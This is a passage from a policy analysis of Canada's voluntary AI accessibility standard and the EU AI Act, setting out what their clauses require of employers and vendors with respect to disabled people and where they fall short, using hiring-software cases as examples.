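The standard is voluntary. It uses "shall" for anything an organisation must do to comply, but no law requires organisations to comply. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, confirms that no Canadian authority can enforce it. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend its standards to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, which could lead to binding rules.

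### The main clauses

| Concern | Clauses | What an organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people's role | 10.1, 12.1 | Make every role in creating, buying and overseeing AI accessible to disabled people, and seek their input at every stage |
| Outliers | 11.2.6 | Get disabled people's informed consent to AI-assisted decisions, and offer an equivalent alternative |
| Cumulative harm | 11.2.2, 12.8.2 | Take account of small harms that add up, and keep a public registry of harms and contested decisions |
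| Decisions without AI | 11.4.3, 12.11 | Let people ask for a decision made without AI, or for a human to check the AI's decision |
| Testing | 12.5.2, 12.6.3 | Pay disabled people or their organisations to test a system before it goes into use |
| Stopping | 12.13.3 | Halt a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria, until someone fixes the problem |

The clause on outliers is based on Treviranus's view that more data cannot solve every problem, which she meant her driverless-car test to illustrate. The clause states that even with proportional representation, disabled people "will likely remain outliers or marginalized minorities". The standard calls the resulting harm "statistical discrimination". Its definition of that term goes further than the clause, describing statistical reasoning as "inaccurate or wrong" for anyone who is not average. This is too strong, because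 a cautious driverless car or a retrained speech recogniser can work for people who are far from average.

The committee kept technical fixes in the standard. Clause 11.1 requires organisations to make sure that disabled people are not underrepresented in training data, to tune systems until they work comparably well for disabled people, and to report results for them separately. A company that follows the standard must also let people opt out of the system if these fixes do not work for them.

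The clause on separate results specifies figures for "people with disabilities" but doesn't require a breakdown by type of disability. An employer could publish a single pass rate for all disabled applicants that hides the failure of nearly every Deaf applicant, as in the example of the test without captions. Under another clause, organisations are to assess the impact on as broad a range of disabled people as possible. A careful auditor would take that as a reason to break the figures down, but others might overlook it.

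Some researchers would object to the categories themselves. *Cripping AI* (2026) argues for going beyond making AI accessible. One of its principles is that researchers should examine how AI practices make certain people "disabled", instead of relying on a rigid division between disabled and non-disabled people. But auditors need some division to report separate results for each group. They could reduce the problem by asking about particular barriers, such as being unable to hear audio, instead of whether someone is disabled.

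The standard only partly addresses the objection about vagueness. The committee deliberately avoided technical precision, reasoning that disabled people's needs vary and AI changes quickly, and it expects later parts of the standard to give more exact guidance. A manager buying software now has a long list of tasks, and an engineer choosing between two models learns to compare separate results and use accuracy measures that capture harm to outliers. But no clause specifies how small a gap counts as "comparable", or which model to choose if one works better for blind users and the other for deaf users.

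### Three requirements applied to hiring software

The standard did not bind the American employers in the cases of D.K. and Jill Hughes, and D.K.'s interview took place 18 months before the standard was published. Their complaints still illustrate well what its clauses would require.

Under clause 12.6.3, an employer that buys an AI system must pay disabled people or disability organisations to test its accessibility and assess its impact before anyone uses it. Independent experts must also check that the system meets the criteria before the purchase is final. A Deaf tester would probably have noticed the missing subtitles that D.K. describes. But the clause does not specify which disabled people should do the testing, so an employer could hire two blind testers and still meet its wording. The equivalent clause for developers, 12.5.2, is better because it specifies "relevant" disabled people.

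Clause 10.2.3 covers AI offered as an accommodation. The employer has to work with the person who will use it to find out whether it might put them at a disadvantage. If software generated the subtitles, Intuit would have had to discuss with D.K. whether they were accurate enough for tax terms before telling her to use them in place of the captioner she had asked for. If the platform used no AI, for example because it only recorded video and showed human-written subtitles, these clauses would not apply, and D.K. would have to rely on ordinary accessibility and accommodation rules.

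Clause 11.4.3 lets people ask for a person to make a decision instead of AI, or to supervise the software and check the result. It covers "clients", "employees" and "other impacted individuals", so an applicant would not have to disclose a disability to use it. Someone like Hughes, with a gap in her résumé after cancer treatment, would learn that software was screening applications and could ask for either option. The alternative has to be as thorough and as quick as the automated process.

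If 10,000 people apply and 5% ask for a human reviewer, at ten minutes per résumé, the employer needs about 83 hours of a recruiter's time. A large company can spare that. If half the applicants ask, it needs about 833 hours and loses much of the software's benefit.

A human reader may not help Hughes, since recruiters can also hold a gap against an applicant. The requirements to retain people with expertise in disabled people's needs (clause 12.11) and to prevent bias from proxies (clause 11.2.5) therefore matter. Asking for a human reader could itself become a proxy for disability if mostly disabled people ask. D.K. had a similar worry about asking to skip her interview. An employer could reduce this risk by also sending human readers a random sample of other applications, without telling them which applicants had asked.

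The right to an alternative works for hiring and benefits because people have time to request one. It does not help a wheelchair user at a crossing, who cannot ask for a human to drive the approaching car.

**Cumulative harm.** Suppose software at each of 20 employers lowers a disabled applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 8%. An employer with 100 disabled applicants would interview about eight instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if one applicant applies to all 20 employers and their decisions are independent, her risk of getting no interviews rises from 12% to 19%. If all the employers use the same software, the decisions are not independent, and she may be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

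Clause 11.2.2 requires organisations to consider this kind of harm even if no single decision counts as high-impact. If the threatened harm is serious or irreversible, organisations cannot use "lack of quantifiable certainty" as a reason to delay preventing it. For example, an employer could not put off acting on a credible complaint about employment gaps until it had enough disabled applicants for a statistical test.

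Each organisation also has to publish a registry of harms, barriers and contested decisions. With such registries, Derek Mobley could have looked for other complaints about Workday's software, but he would have had to search each employer's separately, because the standard requires organisations to contribute to a shared monitoring system only if one exists. The registries would also leave out people who never realised that software had harmed them.

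### Whether organisations follow it

The launch announcement describes what the standard "can help" organisations do but does not name any that have adopted it, as would be expected on the day of publication. The announcement is not evidence that practice has changed. Better evidence would be an employer cancelling a purchase because disabled testers found a fault, a working public registry, or figures showing that people who asked for a human decision did as well as everyone else.

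Organisations can use the standard "in whole or in part", according to the announcement. This makes it easier to start, but it also lets a company adopt the clauses on screen readers and omit those on the human alternative, the registry and the duty to halt a failing system. When a vendor advertises the standard, a buyer should ask which clauses the vendor follows and who checked. AccessiBe's settlement over its claims about website accessibility shows why buyers should not rely on the advertisement alone.

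### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding but requires less on disability than Canada's standard. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and for access to essential public services. Article 16(l) requires providers of these systems to meet the accessibility requirements of two existing European directives. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU AI Act*, says this requirement has received much less attention than the others but may have real practical effects.

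Canada's accessibility clauses rely on a Canadian edition of EN 301 549 that is identical to the European technical standard, so builders in both places can use much of the same guidance about screen readers, captions and keyboard controls. But an accessible tool can still make unfair decisions. A blind recruiter might be able to use every part of a résumé screener that rejects everyone with a gap in their employment. For that problem, the Act relies on a separate duty to look for and correct bias in the data, which is a technical fairness fix.

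The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Recital 29* describes the concern as AI that distorts people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. A chatbot designed to press people with intellectual disabilities into expensive loans could fall under the ban. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a disabled applicant probably would not, because it does not manipulate her.

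In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems, including the one on accessibility.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to disability | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
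| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

The duties for hiring were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The delay may be longer than 16 months for some products, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor could start selling an inaccessible interview platform in November 2027 and keep selling the same model to private employers for years without breaching Article 16(l). Other European laws on accessibility and discrimination would still apply.

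Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the official European standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from the European Parliament's research service. Canada's standard is therefore detailed but voluntary, while most of Europe's legal duties have not started and most of the standards that would explain how to meet them are still missing.

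Providers of high-risk systems could already, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as health records to find and correct bias. The amendments also extend this permission, in a new Article 4a, to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

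In its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Disability Forum accepts that biased AI can harm disabled people. But it objects to companies processing such data without people's consent, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*. Article 4a raises the disclosure problem again, because it helps auditors by taking the choice to disclose away from disabled people. The Canadian standard lets people withdraw consent at any time without penalty, and requires organisations to involve disabled people in decisions about data collected without consent. This gives people more control, but audits become weaker if many withdraw.

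The Forum also complains that companies will disclose less about some products. Some companies can decide that their product is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area. They must still register it, but in less detail than before. The Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* calls this registration a weaker but still important safeguard. Disability organisations would find it harder to challenge a hiring tool if its register entry told them little.

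### Taking part and having a say

"Nothing about us without us" is a long-standing slogan of the disability movement, and Accessibility Standards Canada includes a version of it in its principles. The slogan can mean very different things in practice. A company might ask disabled people for comments, pay them for their work, give them votes, or let them stop the project.

The Canadian standard is strongest on the first two. Many clauses require organisations to seek feedback or "solicit input", and testers must receive fair pay. Clause 12.2.2 goes further and requires that disabled people who may be affected be "active participants in the decisions" about risk. Clause 12.8.3 requires organisations to set the limits of acceptable risk together with national disability organisations. But no clause gives disabled people a fixed number of votes. The standard requires that disabled people be included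 in governance, but only recommends giving them seats on boards and management committees.

Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024), in *Disability data futures*, set out four proposals for giving disabled people a larger role, each written by one of the four contributors:

- Denis Newman-Griffis imagines a health record that patients, clinicians and people in their support networks write together. AI would help to organise their accounts without merging them into one official version.
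- Bonnielin Swenor wants better data on disability. She cites a review of 30 national surveys by the US government, none of which had procedures to make taking part accessible to disabled people.
- Rupa Valdez would combine accessible design with research methods in which a community helps to decide which problems AI should be used for in the first place.
- Gillian Mason wants disabled people to lead the institutions that build and regulate AI, with money and staff to support them.

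The shared record would help with the problem Bennett and Keyes raised about autism, that a diagnosis counts for more than a person's own account. If a man's record contains his view that he needs 30 hours of help a week and a clinician's view that he needs 15, someone still has to set his budget, but that person would at least see the disagreement.

Swenor's proposal is close to ordinary technical work, and it shows that justice can also require better data. Current surveys mostly ask what people have difficulty doing, and she points out that this misses many people with long COVID or psychiatric disabilities. An auditor who used those surveys to estimate how many disabled job applicants to expect would start with too low a number.

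Mason's proposal most clearly transfers power, but it could put the burden on a few people. She notes that disabled leaders already do much of the work to create access for themselves and those who come after them, so she asks for resources as well as posts. A disabled director would also not speak for everyone, as the disagreements over ableist language showed. The chapter's contributors were imagining better institutions and did not test any of these ideas.

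Disabled people who run a project themselves do not need to be invited to take part, as the StammerTalk volunteers showed by collecting their own recordings. But most people affected by hiring software or benefits systems cannot build a replacement.

### When people want a system stopped

Consultation can make an unwanted system harder to stop. Suppose an employer asks 20 disabled people about a planned video interview that scores applicants' speech. Twelve say not to use it, but all 20 also answer questions about the design and ask for captions and more time. The employer adds both, goes ahead, and announces that it consulted 20 disabled people and acted on their suggestions. The announcement is accurate but leaves out that most of them opposed using the system. The employer can then answer later critics by saying that disabled people helped to design the interview.

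The employer in this example has sought feedback, as clause 12.5.3 requires. Under other clauses, applicants could still decline to let the software score them, and the system might fail the equity criteria. But if the system met those criteria, no clause would require the employer to follow the advice of the twelve people it consulted. The duty to halt a system applies when accessibility or equity gets worse, and does not mention systems that work as intended but that disabled people do not want. The consultations on Australia's support budgets had the same limit.

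In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes wrote that a concern with justice should guide the "withholding" of AI as well as its use. Clause 11.3.2 of the Canadian standard rules out some uses in advance: analysing disabled people's emotions, sorting them by their bodily features, and predicting that they will commit crimes. An interview tool that rated applicants' enthusiasm from their faces would break this rule if used on an autistic applicant, however accurate it was. Emotify, the test the ACLU wants California to investigate, might not break it, because Emotify has applicants interpret other people's expressions.

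For everything else, the standard mainly lets individuals refuse the system for themselves. That helps the applicant who asks for a human, but the system stays in place for everyone who does not know about the option or is afraid to use it. A modest improvement would be for organisations to ask disabled people at the start whether to use the system at all, publish the answers, and give written reasons for going ahead against the majority's advice. In the example above, the employer would then have to report the twelve objections along with the captions.

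A stronger requirement would let disability organisations block a system. This makes most sense when people cannot avoid the system, such as one used to set public support budgets. It is harder to justify for a tool that people choose to use. Some blind people may want an app that tells them who has entered the room, while other disabled people fear the surveillance it makes possible. If one organisation could veto the app, it would take the decision away from some disabled people on behalf of others.
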